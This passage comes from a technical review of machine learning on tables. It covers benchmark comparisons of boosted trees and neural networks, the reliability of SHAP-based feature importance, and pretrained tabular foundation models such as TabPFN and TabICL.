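Lundberg's team compared boosted trees with neural networks on three medical datasets. Between 2021 and 2024, other teams repeated the comparison on dozens and then hundreds of tables, partly because developers had begun to report that their new neural networks beat boosted trees. Nearly all of these networks are trained from scratch on each table.

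### Networks that borrow from trees

Two of the new networks appeared in 2019, a few months after the TreeSHAP preprint. *TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) presented a network from Google that processes each row in several steps. At each step, a learned mask gives most columns a weight of zero, so the step uses only a few of them, much as a path through a tree does. The masks also show which columns the network used for each row.

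TabNet classified 96.99% of the test rows correctly on a dataset of forest types, and XGBoost classified 89.34% correctly. On a dataset of poker hands, TabNet scored 99.2% and XGBoost 71.1%. But the XGBoost settings for the forest data came from an earlier paper, and TabNet matched the trees or did slightly worse on four customer and census datasets.

Popov, Morozov and Babenko (2019), in *Neural Oblivious Decision Ensembles for Deep Learning on Tabular Data*, built a neural network, NODE, out of softened decision trees. An ordinary split sends a row entirely down one branch, so moving the cut point slightly usually changes nothing. This leaves gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, with no slope to follow. NODE sends each row partly down both branches, with weights that change gradually as the cut point moves.

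The NODE team tested their model on six datasets with 400,000 to 10.5 million training rows. With default settings, NODE beat both CatBoost and XGBoost on all six. After 50 steps of automated tuning for the tree libraries, XGBoost won on two. A plain layered network also beat both tree libraries on three of the six, once by a tiny margin, so there was already evidence in 2019 that trees do not always win on very large tables.

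### Testing the networks on each other's data

Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2021), in *Tabular Data*, asked whether the new networks would do as well on datasets their developers had not chosen. They took three datasets from each of the papers on TabNet, NODE and a third network, DNF-Net, and added two that none of the papers had used. The 11 datasets had between 7,000 and about a million rows, and every model got 1,000 steps of tuning on each.

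XGBoost was the best single model on five datasets. Nine of the datasets came from the papers that introduced the networks, and on six of those the network from the dataset's own paper beat XGBoost. The networks did much worse on datasets from each other's papers. The table shows how far each model fell short of the best result, averaged over the datasets not taken from its own paper.

| Model | Average shortfall |
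|---|---|
| XGBoost and four networks combined | 2.32% |
| XGBoost | 3.34% |
| Four networks combined | 6.91% |
| 1D-CNN | 7.56% |
| TabNet | 10.51% |
| DNF-Net | 11.96% |
| NODE | 14.21% |

Shwartz-Ziv and Armon suggest that the developers may have presented datasets on which their network happened to do well, or may have tuned it more thoroughly on those datasets. Weak baselines probably also favored the networks. On the forest data, TabNet's large lead over XGBoost almost disappeared after XGBoost was tuned for 1,000 steps, with TabNet scoring 3.01 and XGBoost 3.13 (lower is better).

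XGBoost and the networks combined did best, which suggests that the two kinds of model make different mistakes. Someone who needs only accuracy may therefore do better with both than with either alone.

### Two replies from the neural network side

Also in June 2021, two other teams argued that the problem was how people trained and designed networks for tables. Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, used a plain network with nine layers of 512 units and concentrated on regularisation, the techniques that stop a model from memorising its training rows. These include dropout and training on blends of two rows. For each dataset, their program searched for up to four days for the best combination of 13 such techniques.

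On 40 classification datasets with between 452 and 416,188 rows, the regularised network beat XGBoost on 26, lost on 12 and tied on 2 (p = 6 × 10⁻⁴). Each dataset had only one split into training and test rows, so individual wins could be luck, but luck is an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern. The experiment also confirmed that TabNet and NODE did not beat well-tuned boosted trees.

In *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021) tuned all their models under one protocol on 11 datasets with between 20,640 and 1.2 million rows, then trained each one 15 times. They recommended two designs that later benchmarks adopted. ResNet, borrowed from image recognition, has layers that each add a correction to their input. FT-Transformer turns each value in a row into a list of numbers, then combines information across columns.

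FT-Transformer was the best network on most datasets, but the team concluded that there was "still no universally superior solution" among networks and boosted trees. The 11 datasets are unusual for tabular data because only one has categorical columns and another consists of images.

### Forty-five datasets and equal budgets

These studies disagreed partly because each team picked its own datasets and tuning budget. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) set rules for both in advance. They accepted a dataset only if its columns measured different kinds of things, which ruled out images and sensor signals. They also left out time series, most artificial data, and tables on which a linear model came within 5% of both a boosted model and a ResNet. This left 45 datasets.

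To keep other problems out of the comparison, the team removed all missing values, dropped categorical columns with more than 20 categories, and balanced the classes. They also cut larger training sets to 10,000 rows. Every model got about 400 runs of random search per dataset, which tries random settings and keeps the best. The team then reshuffled the runs 15 times to estimate how well each model would have done with fewer runs.

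Random forests and two kinds of boosted trees beat all four neural networks at every number of runs tested. Giving each model the same number of runs favoured the networks, because a network run usually takes longer. The trees' lead was larger when models were compared by computing time instead. The lead was narrower on tables with only numerical columns, but most of it remained, so categorical columns are not the main reason networks struggle.

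Grinsztajn and colleagues also gave a reason why Kadra's team got a different result. The 40 datasets Kadra's team used included some based on games, where a fixed rule determines the outcome. The regularised network did very well on these, which contributed markedly to its overall result. The poker hands used to test TabNet are the same kind of data. Few hospital or business tables follow an exact rule, so excluding game data seems right for judging the claim about boosted trees.

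### Irregular relationships

The 2022 team then altered the data to find out what gave trees their advantage. They used only classification tasks with numerical columns, and kept each table's five most important columns for the first experiment, which smoothed the outcomes in the training data. It replaced each row's outcome with a weighted average over all rows, where the weight $K$ is larger for rows with similar features:

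$$\tilde y_i = \frac{\sum_j K(x_i, x_j)\,y_j}{\sum_j K(x_i, x_j)}$$

Suppose five patients, ordered by age, have outcomes of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. If we replace each outcome with a weighted average, giving the patient a weight of 1 and each immediate neighbour a weight of ½, the outcomes become 0, 2.5, 5, 2.5 and 0, so the peak is lower and wider.

Light smoothing markedly lowered the trees' accuracy on the test data but barely changed the networks'. Removing the sharp peaks should not have hurt the trees if the peaks were noise, so they were real detail that the networks had not been learning. Trees learn jumps easily because their predictions are made of steps, while networks tend towards smooth functions. Grinsztajn and colleagues add that careful regularisation and training may help networks learn irregular patterns, so their finding does not contradict Kadra's.

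One of their examples may overstate how well a random forest would forecast. On data from an electricity market, using only the two most important columns, a random forest was 85% accurate and a plain neural network 80%. The forest had learned an irregular pattern in the date column. If the test rows come from the same days as the training rows, as they would with a random split, the forest can use what happened on those days, which is information that nobody forecasting future prices would have.

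### Useless columns

Many tables contain columns that barely help predict the outcome. The team ranked columns by importance with a random forest and dropped the least important ones. Boosted trees lost little accuracy until more than half the columns were gone. Boosted trees trained on only the dropped columns predicted poorly, so most of those columns were uninformative rather than copies of better ones.

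Dropping uninformative columns narrowed the gap between ResNet and the trees, and adding columns of random numbers widened it. A tree uses an uninformative column only if that column happens to give the best split. A plain network mixes all the columns in its first layer, so training has to push the weights of the uninformative ones towards zero. FT-Transformer, which processes columns separately before combining them, was less affected.

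### Columns that mean something separately

The last experiment rotated the data, which replaces the columns with mixtures of them. Take four invented patients, with age and blood pressure in standard deviations from the average. Only age affects their risk. Rotating the table by 45 degrees replaces the columns with (age + pressure)/√2 and (pressure − age)/√2:

| Age | Blood pressure | First mixture | Second mixture | Risk |
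|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.4 | 0 | Low |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1.4 | Low |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1.4 | High |
| +1 | +1 | +1.4 | 0 | High |

In the original table, a tree can separate the low-risk patients from the high-risk ones with one question, whether age is above 0. After the rotation, it needs two questions. With hundreds of patients, the border between the groups becomes a diagonal line, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase of many small splits.

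The rotation barely affects a plain network. Subtracting the second mixture from the first gives age multiplied by 1.4, and the network's first layer already computes weighted sums of this kind. But this flexibility also means that the network gains nothing from the original layout. It has to learn from the data that age alone matters, while a tree tests age on its own from the start.

When the team randomly rotated their real datasets, ResNet's accuracy stayed the same while the other models became less accurate. The ranking reversed, with the networks ahead of the trees. ResNet's insensitivity to rotation also helps explain its trouble with irrelevant features. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that any learning method unaffected by rotation needs, in the worst case, a number of training rows that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features.

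Trees benefit from people's choices about what to record. A hospital stores age and blood pressure in separate columns because each means something to a doctor. SHAP values for single columns are useful for the same reason, while a SHAP value for (age + pressure)/√2 would be hard to interpret.

### When the choice hardly matters

*When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) was the largest comparison at the time, with 19 algorithms tested on 176 classification datasets of between 32 and about a million rows. For each data split, each algorithm got up to 10 hours and up to 30 settings, one default and 29 random. The team trained 538,650 models in total.

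Most of the algorithms finished on 98 of the datasets. The table shows average ranks for a selection, where 1 is best and 19 is worst.

| Model | All 98 datasets | The 57 with at most 1,250 rows |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 5.50 | 5.37 |
| XGBoost | 6.87 | 8.30 |
| ResNet | 7.65 | 6.75 |
| Random forest | 8.26 | 7.65 |
| LightGBM | 8.46 | 10.00 |
| Plain network (the better of two) | 9.85 | 9.77 |
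| Linear model | 12.18 | 10.21 |

CatBoost was the best of the models trained from scratch, though TabPFN, a pretrained network, performed almost as well. But almost every algorithm ranked first on at least one dataset and last on another. The choice of tree library mattered as much as the choice between trees and networks. ResNet ranked ahead of LightGBM overall, and also ahead of XGBoost on the small datasets.

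Many of the boosted trees' wins were by less than 1% of the range between the best and worst algorithms. The team rescaled accuracy on each dataset so that the worst algorithm scored 0 and the best 1, and called a family of models high-performing if one of its members scored at least 0.99. By this standard, boosted trees had only a slight edge over neural networks and simple baselines such as random forests. When the team raised the threshold to 0.9999, boosted trees were the only high-performing family on most datasets.

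On about a third of the datasets, trying 30 random settings for CatBoost improved its results by more than the gap between the best boosted model and the best network, both with default settings. McElfresh and colleagues advise trying simple baselines first, then a lightly tuned CatBoost, and only then anything else.

They also looked for dataset properties that predict which method does better. Boosted trees did relatively well when columns were skewed or had extreme values, when some classes were rare, and when there were many rows for each column. An extreme value can distort a network's weighted sums, but a tree split depends only on which side of the cut point the value falls. XGBoost beat all the other algorithms on the seven largest datasets.

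The evidence on size conflicts, though. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained on the same datasets with 10,000 rows and then with 50,000, and the extra rows narrowed the trees' lead in most cases. This tests the effect of adding rows more directly than comparing different datasets, as McElfresh and colleagues did, but it covers only 14 comparisons. In the McElfresh comparison, larger datasets may also differ from smaller ones in other ways, and the correlation between size and XGBoost's results was only about 0.2, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

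### The networks of 2024

Two networks narrowed the gap further in 2024. RealMLP, by David Holzmüller, Léo Grinsztajn and Ingo Steinwart, is a plain layered network with small improvements and carefully chosen default settings. TabM, by Yury Gorishniy and others at Yandex, is a single network that behaves like many networks sharing most of their weights, and averages their predictions. This gives networks the benefit of combining many models, which boosted trees and random forests already had.

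Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded in their survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* that early neural networks lagged behind tree ensembles but that recent ones were competitive or better. They also noted that methods' performance is unstable from one dataset to the next.

*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger benchmark that compares eight models with default settings on 3,030 datasets. RealMLP was far better than a plain network. Among 1,815 datasets small enough for TabPFN, a boosted model did best on 31.6%, a network trained from scratch did best on 33.9%, and TabPFN did best on 34.5%.

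This near tie probably understates how well boosted trees perform. The benchmark limited them to 100 trees, while tuned models often have thousands, and it cut off extreme values, which trees handle better than networks do, in every numerical column. It also compared four networks trained from scratch with three boosted models, so the networks had one more chance to come first. However, the default settings do show what a user gets without tuning.

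### Disputes about the benchmarks

By 2024 researchers were arguing about the test data as much as the models. Many benchmark tables are old. Two that Gorishniy's team used, on California house prices and American incomes, come from papers published in 1997 and 1996. Developers who test on the same tables for years can end up designing models that suit those tables. The TabReD benchmark was a response to this, with eight datasets drawn from competitions and recent company data.

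A related problem is leakage, where the training data includes information that would not be available in real use. The electricity example above may be a case of it. The OmniTabBench team split all 3,030 datasets at random, as Lundberg's team did in its hospital comparison, even though some of them probably have a time order. A model that fills gaps in past data well may not predict future data well.

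The choice of datasets can also determine which model wins. McElfresh and colleagues built a set of hard datasets by keeping those where simple models did badly and only a few algorithms did well. Boosted trees were the best models on most of them, so the team added datasets on which trees did badly. That made the set more varied, but an average over it no longer measures how often trees win in general.

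There is no neutral way to decide how much tuning and ensembling a fair comparison should allow. Kadra's team allowed days of search for each dataset, McElfresh's allowed 30 settings, and OmniTabBench allowed none. Long searches tend to help networks, whose default settings have usually been worse than those of trees, and short searches favour trees. An ensemble of networks may be a fairer match for a boosted model of a thousand trees than a single network is, but it takes longer and costs more to train and run.

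### From three medical datasets to tables in general

If trees and networks were evenly matched, trees would still win on three datasets in a row one time in eight. In OmniTabBench, the ranking of models varied widely between random samples of fewer than 50 datasets, and in some samples a single network or boosted model ranked ahead of all the others.

The later benchmarks mostly support the weaker version of the generalisation. On average, boosted trees beat the plain kind of network that Lundberg's team used, and they take less computing time. The 2022 benchmark is especially relevant to the mortality and kidney data, whose sizes are close to its limit of 10,000 training rows. It had no missing values, so the trees' lead in that benchmark cannot come from filling gaps in the networks' data, as Lundberg's team did. Among the Lundberg datasets, the trees had their clearest lead on the hospital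 data, which has by far the most columns. The experiment with useless columns gives reason to expect this, although one case cannot confirm it.

The journal paper's stronger claim, that trees win consistently, goes too far. CatBoost and XGBoost lead on average, but a network wins on many individual tables, and the difference is often too small to matter. ResNet also did better than XGBoost on small datasets. When the lead is as small as the 0.005 in the mortality result, an analyst could choose either model for other reasons, such as how easy it is to explain.

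## Up to 2026: how far averaged local explanations can be trusted

Choosing a model because it is easy to explain makes sense only if the explanations are reliable. Boosted trees are usually explained with a SHAP summary plot, and people draw conclusions from its mean absolute SHAP scores that go well beyond what those scores measure. They drop the lowest-ranked features, call the top feature the main driver, and sometimes act on it.

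### A feature with a score of zero

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* shows that a feature may not be safe to drop just because its aggregate SHAP value is near zero. The result concerns interventional SHAP, which creates impossible rows of data. The model's outputs for those rows can cancel a feature's real effect.

Suppose a hospital has four treatment plans. Only children get plans P and Q, only adults get R and S, and each plan has the same number of patients. A model gives these risk scores, with brackets around combinations that never occur:

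| Plan | Child | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | (20) |
| Q | 40 | (80) |
| R | (20) | 60 |
| S | (80) | 40 |

For a child on plan P, the average output is 50 if nothing is known, 40 if only the plan is known, 50 if only the age group is known, and 60 if both are known. The SHAP value of the plan is therefore ½[(40 − 50) + (60 − 50)] = 0. It is zero for every other patient too, so the plan's mean absolute SHAP value is zero and the age group gets all the credit. Yet among real patients the plan determines the score, while children and adults both average 50, so an analyst who dropped the plan would lose everything the model had learned.

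The paper's example is a model of two features whose data points form a ring. The output varies with the first feature all the way around the ring, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on it. An optimisation program found outputs off the ring that produce this result. Boosted tree libraries don't optimise for this, so an exact zero should be rare in practice, but partial cancellation could happen by accident.

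The team proved that the problem disappears if the analyst also includes the combinations that never occur. A feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of the columns' values if and only if the model ignores that feature on all of them. In practice, the analyst shuffles each column separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. In the hospital example, shuffling creates rows such as an adult on plan P, where the plan's SHAP value is −20. Over all eight combinations, the plan's mean absolute SHAP value is 10, the same as the age group's.

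The guarantee is weak for scores that are small but not zero. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and a feature's score on the shuffled data is at most $\epsilon$, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared difference below $d^2\epsilon$. With 48 features and a score of 0.001, the bound is 2.3, which is useless because the difference can never exceed 1. Shuffling also creates impossible rows, which alone can raise a feature's score, so it makes low scores more trustworthy but not high ones. The team itself says that better methods exist for choosing features.

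A more direct check is to change a low-scoring feature and see whether the prediction moves. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, did this for models of California house prices and wine quality, all tree ensembles with errors close to the best. On average, 33% of the features that SHAP marked as irrelevant for house prices still shifted the prediction or its explanation by more than a set tolerance when changed, as did 28% for wine. Those datasets have only 8 and 11 features, probably all relevant, so the rates may be lower on tables with many useless columns.

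### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

High scores have a different weakness, since they can depend on chance when features are strongly correlated. In the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, the radius, perimeter and area of cells are almost interchangeable, so a boosted model can use any of them and predict equally well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that boosting favors whichever one it uses first. If the first tree splits on radius, it removes part of the signal, and what remains fits radius slightly better than perimeter. Later trees then tend to choose radius again. After thousands of trees, radius has most of the credit, although a different random seed might have given it to perimeter.

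They simulated 5,000 rows with 50 features in ten groups of five. Features in the same group were correlated and contributed equally to the outcome. They repeated the whole process 50 times and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from different runs, where 1 means the same ranking every time. On the Breast Cancer dataset, they kept the data fixed and changed only the training.

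| Models explained | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Breast Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.376 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | not given |
| Average over models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.862 |
| Average over deliberately varied models | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.925 |

The differences in the simulation are small, partly because the groups differ in importance and every method puts them in roughly the right order. On the Breast Cancer data, where 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9, the ranking from one tuned model does little to predict the ranking from another.

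The large model is weaker evidence for first-mover bias than it looks, because it had other problems. It was already the least stable model with uncorrelated features, and its prediction error at correlation 0.9 was about 20% higher than the tuned model's. A more direct test varied only the number of trees. As trees were added, the share of a group's importance that went to its top feature kept growing in a single boosted model, but stayed flat in an average over independent models with the same total number of trees.

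The proposed remedy, DASH, trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings and restricts each tree to between 10% and 50% of the columns. It drops the models that predict poorly, selects up to 30 that use the features differently, and averages their SHAP values. Simply retraining with different seeds worked as well as DASH in the simulation, but not on the Breast Cancer data.

In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the same team proved that no ranking method can avoid the problem entirely. Suppose two equally accurate models rank radius and perimeter in opposite orders. Any ranking of the two features must either change between models, which makes it unstable, or misdescribe one of them. A method can avoid both faults only by reporting a tie. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings, and the survey was too small to detect many mild cases.

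The paper also gives a test for ties between features, which needs at least five retrained models. The analyst divides the average difference between two features' scores by its standard error and treats the features as tied if the result is below 1.96. If five models give an average difference of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the result is about 0.9, so the features count as tied.

Averaging across equally good models shows which features they tend to rely on, but the result may not describe the one model that a bank or hospital has deployed. A lender that must explain a refusal needs the SHAP values of the model it used for that decision, even if those of a retrained model would point to a different reason.

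### Several explanations of one decision

Explanations can vary even when the model stays the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained one refused loan application twice with the same trained network. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the second.

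The researchers ran such tests on four tabular datasets with several kinds of model, including XGBoost, changing either the training seed or the random sample of 100 background rows. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets, and resampling the background caused more on the larger ones. The size of the SHAP values often changed little while the order of the top features changed a lot, even for high-confidence predictions.

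They used sampling-based versions of SHAP, so the results do not fully apply to TreeSHAP. For a fixed model, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the same answer every time, and so does interventional TreeSHAP if the analyst uses the same background rows for every explanation.

### Credit for noise in the training data

A model that memorises its training data uses features unrelated to the outcome, and SHAP then assigns them importance. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, trained random forests to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. The ID is only a row number, but it received a nonzero mean absolute SHAP. Columns with many distinct values are the most prone to this, because they offer many cut points and one of them will separate the training rows by luck.

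Loecher considers this a violation of missingness, the property that absent features get no credit. But the forest does split on the ID, so SHAP describes the forest correctly and the fault is in the model.

In a simulation with 50 features, five of them relevant, Loecher measured how well each score separated the relevant features from the noise. On this measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Each tree in the forest can be tested on the rows it did not train on, called out-of-bag rows.

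| Importance score | Separation |
|---|---|
| Gain | 0.10 |
| SHAP, rows each tree trained on | 0.56 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| SHAP, all rows | 0.66 |
| SHAP, out-of-bag rows only | 0.73 |
| Best corrected version of Gain | 0.92 |

Gain did far worse than guessing because the relevant features were among those with the fewest distinct values, and Gain favours features with many.

Out-of-bag rows helped but did not solve the problem, because the forest still raises or lowers its predictions for new passengers according to their IDs. To correct for this, Loecher multiplies each SHAP value by the actual outcome (1 for survived, 0 for died) before averaging. Suppose the ID contributes +0.2, −0.2, +0.2 and −0.2 to the predictions for four new passengers, and the first two survived. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.2, but the products are 0.2, −0.2, 0 and 0, which average to zero.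 On a tree's training rows, the contributions would match the outcomes, so the products would not cancel.

A later version, called "shrunk" SHAP in Loecher's *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (2023), splits the data and shrinks the SHAP values from the training part according to how well they agree with those from the other part. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes a substitute that takes less computation and needs no second set of SHAP values. It computes a range for each feature's contribution and uses the pessimistic end, which lowers the scores of features whose importance is unstable.

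Most of this evidence comes from forests of very deep trees. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) found that the bias in SHAP grows with tree depth, so boosted models with shallow trees should suffer less. These models can still memorise noise if trained for too many rounds. Computing SHAP values on held-out rows is a sensible minimum, and an analyst can also add a column of random numbers before training to see how high it ranks.

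### Influence and accuracy

Mean absolute SHAP measures how far a feature moves the predictions, whether or not it moves them in the right direction. The boosted model for the four hospital patients predicted their stays of 2, 4, 8 and 10 days exactly. Suppose the patients are new to the model, and it has also learned from noise to add 2 days for odd-numbered wards and subtract 2 for even-numbered ones. Patients A and D are in odd-numbered wards, so the predictions become 4, 2, 6 and 12.

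| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Permutation importance | SAGE | Share of R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3 | 18 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Blood pressure | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ward | 2 | 0 | −4 | −0.4 |

Mean absolute SHAP ranks the ward above blood pressure, although the ward only makes the predictions worse. Permutation importance gives the ward zero because shuffling the ward numbers doesn't increase the error. The mean squared error falls from 10 with no features to 4 with all three. SAGE divides this reduction among the features and gives the ward a negative share because it raises the error by 4.

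The last column comes from a method for boosted trees. The model's R² is 0.6 in this example. Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *qshap*, divide it exactly among the features, without SAGE's random sampling. With $Q_S$ as the sum of squared errors when only the features in $S$ are known, and $w_S$ as the usual Shapley weights, feature $j$ gets

$$\phi_j^{R^2} = \frac{1}{Q_\emptyset}\sum_{S \not\ni j} w_S\,\bigl(Q_S - Q_{S \cup \{j\}}\bigr)$$

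Age reduces the error from 40 to 4 (in addition to the ward's 16, if the ward is known) when it comes before blood pressure, and from 36 to 0 when it comes after. The reduction is 36 in both cases, which is 0.9 of 40.

The squared error contains the square of the prediction, so the program needs Shapley values for the squared output as well as the ordinary ones. It computes the squared-output values by going through pairs of leaves, which takes up to $L^2D^2$ steps per row for a tree with $L$ leaves and depth $D$, compared with $LD^2$ for TreeSHAP. For a full tree of depth 6, that is 64 times as many steps. The program does not have to consider pairs of trees, because each new tree's effect on the error depends on the earlier trees only through the residuals they leave.

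The method works only for squared error. It also fills in unknown features by the path-dependent rule, so when features are correlated, the shares can depend on the order of the splits. If the analyst uses the training rows, a feature the model has memorised, such as the ward, will appear to improve accuracy.

Correlation is a problem for other loss-based scores too. If radius and perimeter are nearly identical and a model uses both, shuffling one has a limited effect on the loss because the other still carries the information. *Feature Importance* (2023) examines a score that compares predictions with and without a feature, adjusted for correlation. In a simulation where the score's true value was 5, estimates from standard random forests were too low, and the error grew as the correlation rose.

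### What the model uses and what causes the outcome

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, part of the SHAP package's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere, Scott Lundberg and colleagues warn against reading SHAP plots as lists of causes. They simulated 10,000 customers and trained XGBoost to predict who would renew a subscription. According to the SHAP plots, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and those with larger discounts were less likely to.

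Both patterns are real but useless as advice. Customers who need the product use it more, report more bugs and renew more often. The sales team gives the biggest discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. The model had no column for how much a customer needed the product, so bug reports and discounts served as proxies for it. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and a discount has a small positive one.

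The error with advertising was harder to spot because the plot looked plausible. Ad spending ranked among the top three features and seemed to raise renewals, but it had no effect. The company spent more on customers who used the product often or had a recent upgrade, so ad spending reflected both of these real causes of renewal. XGBoost tends to build simple models, so it used this single column. This limits the 2019 claim that boosted trees beat linear models on interpretability. The trees in Lundberg's earlier simulation did not show this error, but that data probably had no such column.

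When the data include all the common causes, a method called double machine learning can often separate them from the effect of interest. For advertising, it takes three steps:

1. Train a model to predict ad spending from the other columns.
2. Train another to predict renewal from the same columns.
3. Check whether the part of ad spending that the first model missed predicts the part of renewal that the second missed.

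On the simulated customers, this method correctly found no evidence that advertising worked (p = 0.85). For discounts, it wrongly estimated a large negative effect because the data did not include customers' need for the product. Dillon and colleagues say that in such cases only an experiment, or some other source of randomness in who gets a discount, can reveal the effect.

### Questions about what would happen if

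SHAP values may not tell an applicant whether a higher income would have changed the lender's score. This is a question about the model, so confounding is not an issue. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved the limitation in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for every method, including SHAP, whose credits add up to the prediction minus the average and which treats each term of a sum separately.

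The reason is easiest to see with one feature, where the SHAP value is the model's output minus its average output. If a patient with a blood pressure of 140 has an average risk score, the SHAP value is zero whether the score rises, falls or stays level around 140. Changing the model's output at 180 alters the average, and so the SHAP value of the patient at 140, without changing anything near 140. The theorem generalises this to any number of features. For any SHAP value and any behaviour near the patient, a flexible enough class of models contains one with both. Without further assumptions, inferring the behaviour from the SHAP value alone is no better than guessing.

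The theorem covers the worst case over all models in the class, and SHAP values may be more reliable for models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore used neural networks on five small tables and three image datasets to test whether SHAP values could predict if raising a feature would raise the output. The predictions were close to random guessing in almost every test. The tests did not include boosted trees, and the proof assumes models that can represent continuous piecewise linear functions, whereas trees produce step functions. But the argument about 140 and 180 also applies to trees, and the earlier example of Model B, the risk score for cough and fever, showed that two models can have the same SHAP values but respond differently when a symptom clears up.

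*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem mainly shows that simple summaries cannot capture complicated models, which is unsurprising. It argues that crediting features one by one fails even for simple functions of correlated features, and recommends crediting groups instead. The objection is a little unfair, since Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of one-variable polynomials, where the sign of the SHAP value did not match the direction of the effect for at least a quarter of the models.

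They recommend rerunning the model with the feature changed, as many times as the question requires. This can take thousands of runs for a neural network. It is easier for boosted trees, because their output changes only at the cut points stored in the trees. One run for each interval between a feature's cut points gives the exact answer for that feature, with the others held fixed.

### Reading a summary plot

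Take the long tail for high blood protein in the summary plot of the 2020 mortality model. An analyst who states the value function and the background dataset can conclude that blood protein received the credit shown for the people in the tail. Other conclusions need more work:

| Conclusion | Further check |
|---|---|
| The features at the bottom can go | Shuffle the columns and recompute the scores, then retrain without those features and compare the error on held-out rows |
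| One feature matters more than a correlated one | Retrain with several seeds and treat small differences as ties |
| A feature makes predictions more accurate | Use permutation importance, SAGE or the R² shares on held-out rows |
| This person's predicted risk would fall if their blood protein were normal | Change the value and run the model again |
| Treating high blood protein would save lives | Run an experiment, or make a causal analysis with the common causes measured |

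The first four checks need only the data and some computing time. The last check requires knowledge that may not be in the table, and a more accurate model would not supply it.

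## 2025 and 2026: pretrained neural networks overtake boosted trees

Nearly all the networks in the benchmarks of 2021 to 2024 started from random weights and, like boosted trees, learned from one table at a time. A tabular foundation model learns from millions of tables in advance, then predicts on a new table without further training. By November 2026 such models held the top places on the TabArena leaderboard, well ahead of tuned boosted trees.

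### Predicting without fitting

A tabular foundation model keeps its weights fixed when it is given a new table, whereas ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to fit the table. The foundation model takes in the rows with known outcomes, called the context, together with the new row, and computes the prediction in one pass. Most of these models are transformers, which are neural networks built on attention. Attention is an operation that updates each element of the input by combining information from the others in learned proportions.

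The best-known example is TabPFN, from Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues, who published its second version in *Nature* in January 2025. It learned from synthetic tables. For each one, a program draws a random causal graph, in which each variable is a noisy function of others, and generates rows from it. Some variables become the input columns and one becomes the outcome. The program hides the outcome in some rows, and the network learns to give the hidden values a high probability.

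The ideal prediction averages over every process that could have generated the table, as *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a technical report from the company Neuralk, explains:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, g)$$

Here $D$ is the context, $x$ is the new row, $y$ is its outcome, and the sum runs over every process $g$ that could have generated the table. Suppose fever decides who is ill in half of the synthetic tables, cough decides in the other half, and each rule is right 90% of the time where it applies. The context has two patients, one who has only a fever and is ill, and one who has only a cough and is well. The probability of these outcomes is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the fever rule and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under the cough rule, so the fever rule gets about 99% of the weight. For a new patient with only a fever, the ideal predicted probability of illness is 0.99 × 0.9 +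 0.01 × 0.1, or about 89%.

A boosted model could not learn this from two rows, since nothing in them shows how reliable either symptom is. The pretrained network can, because all its training tables followed one of the two rules. If the real table follows a third rule, the same knowledge misleads it.

The choice of synthetic tables therefore matters a lot. Jingang Qu and colleagues, who released the rival model TabICL in 2025, added tables whose outcomes come from random ensembles of trees. These tables contain the abrupt jumps that boosted trees learn easily and networks trained from scratch tended to smooth over.

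### From a thousand rows to a million

TabPFN's second version treats each table cell as a separate element and alternates between attention across a row and attention down a column. Attention down a column compares every row with every other row, so doubling the number of rows quadruples the work.

TabICL avoids most of this work by processing the table in three stages. The first passes information between the cells in each column through a small set of learned summary vectors, so this stage's work grows only in proportion to the number of rows. The second condenses each row into a single vector. The third compares the new row with the training rows, using one vector per row instead of one per cell. Several newer models, including Google's TabFM and Kumo-Tabular, repeat the column and row stages many times.

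Prior Labs, the company that Hollmann, Hutter and Sauraj Gambhir founded, lists the growth of its own models in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026):

| Version | Published | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 million |
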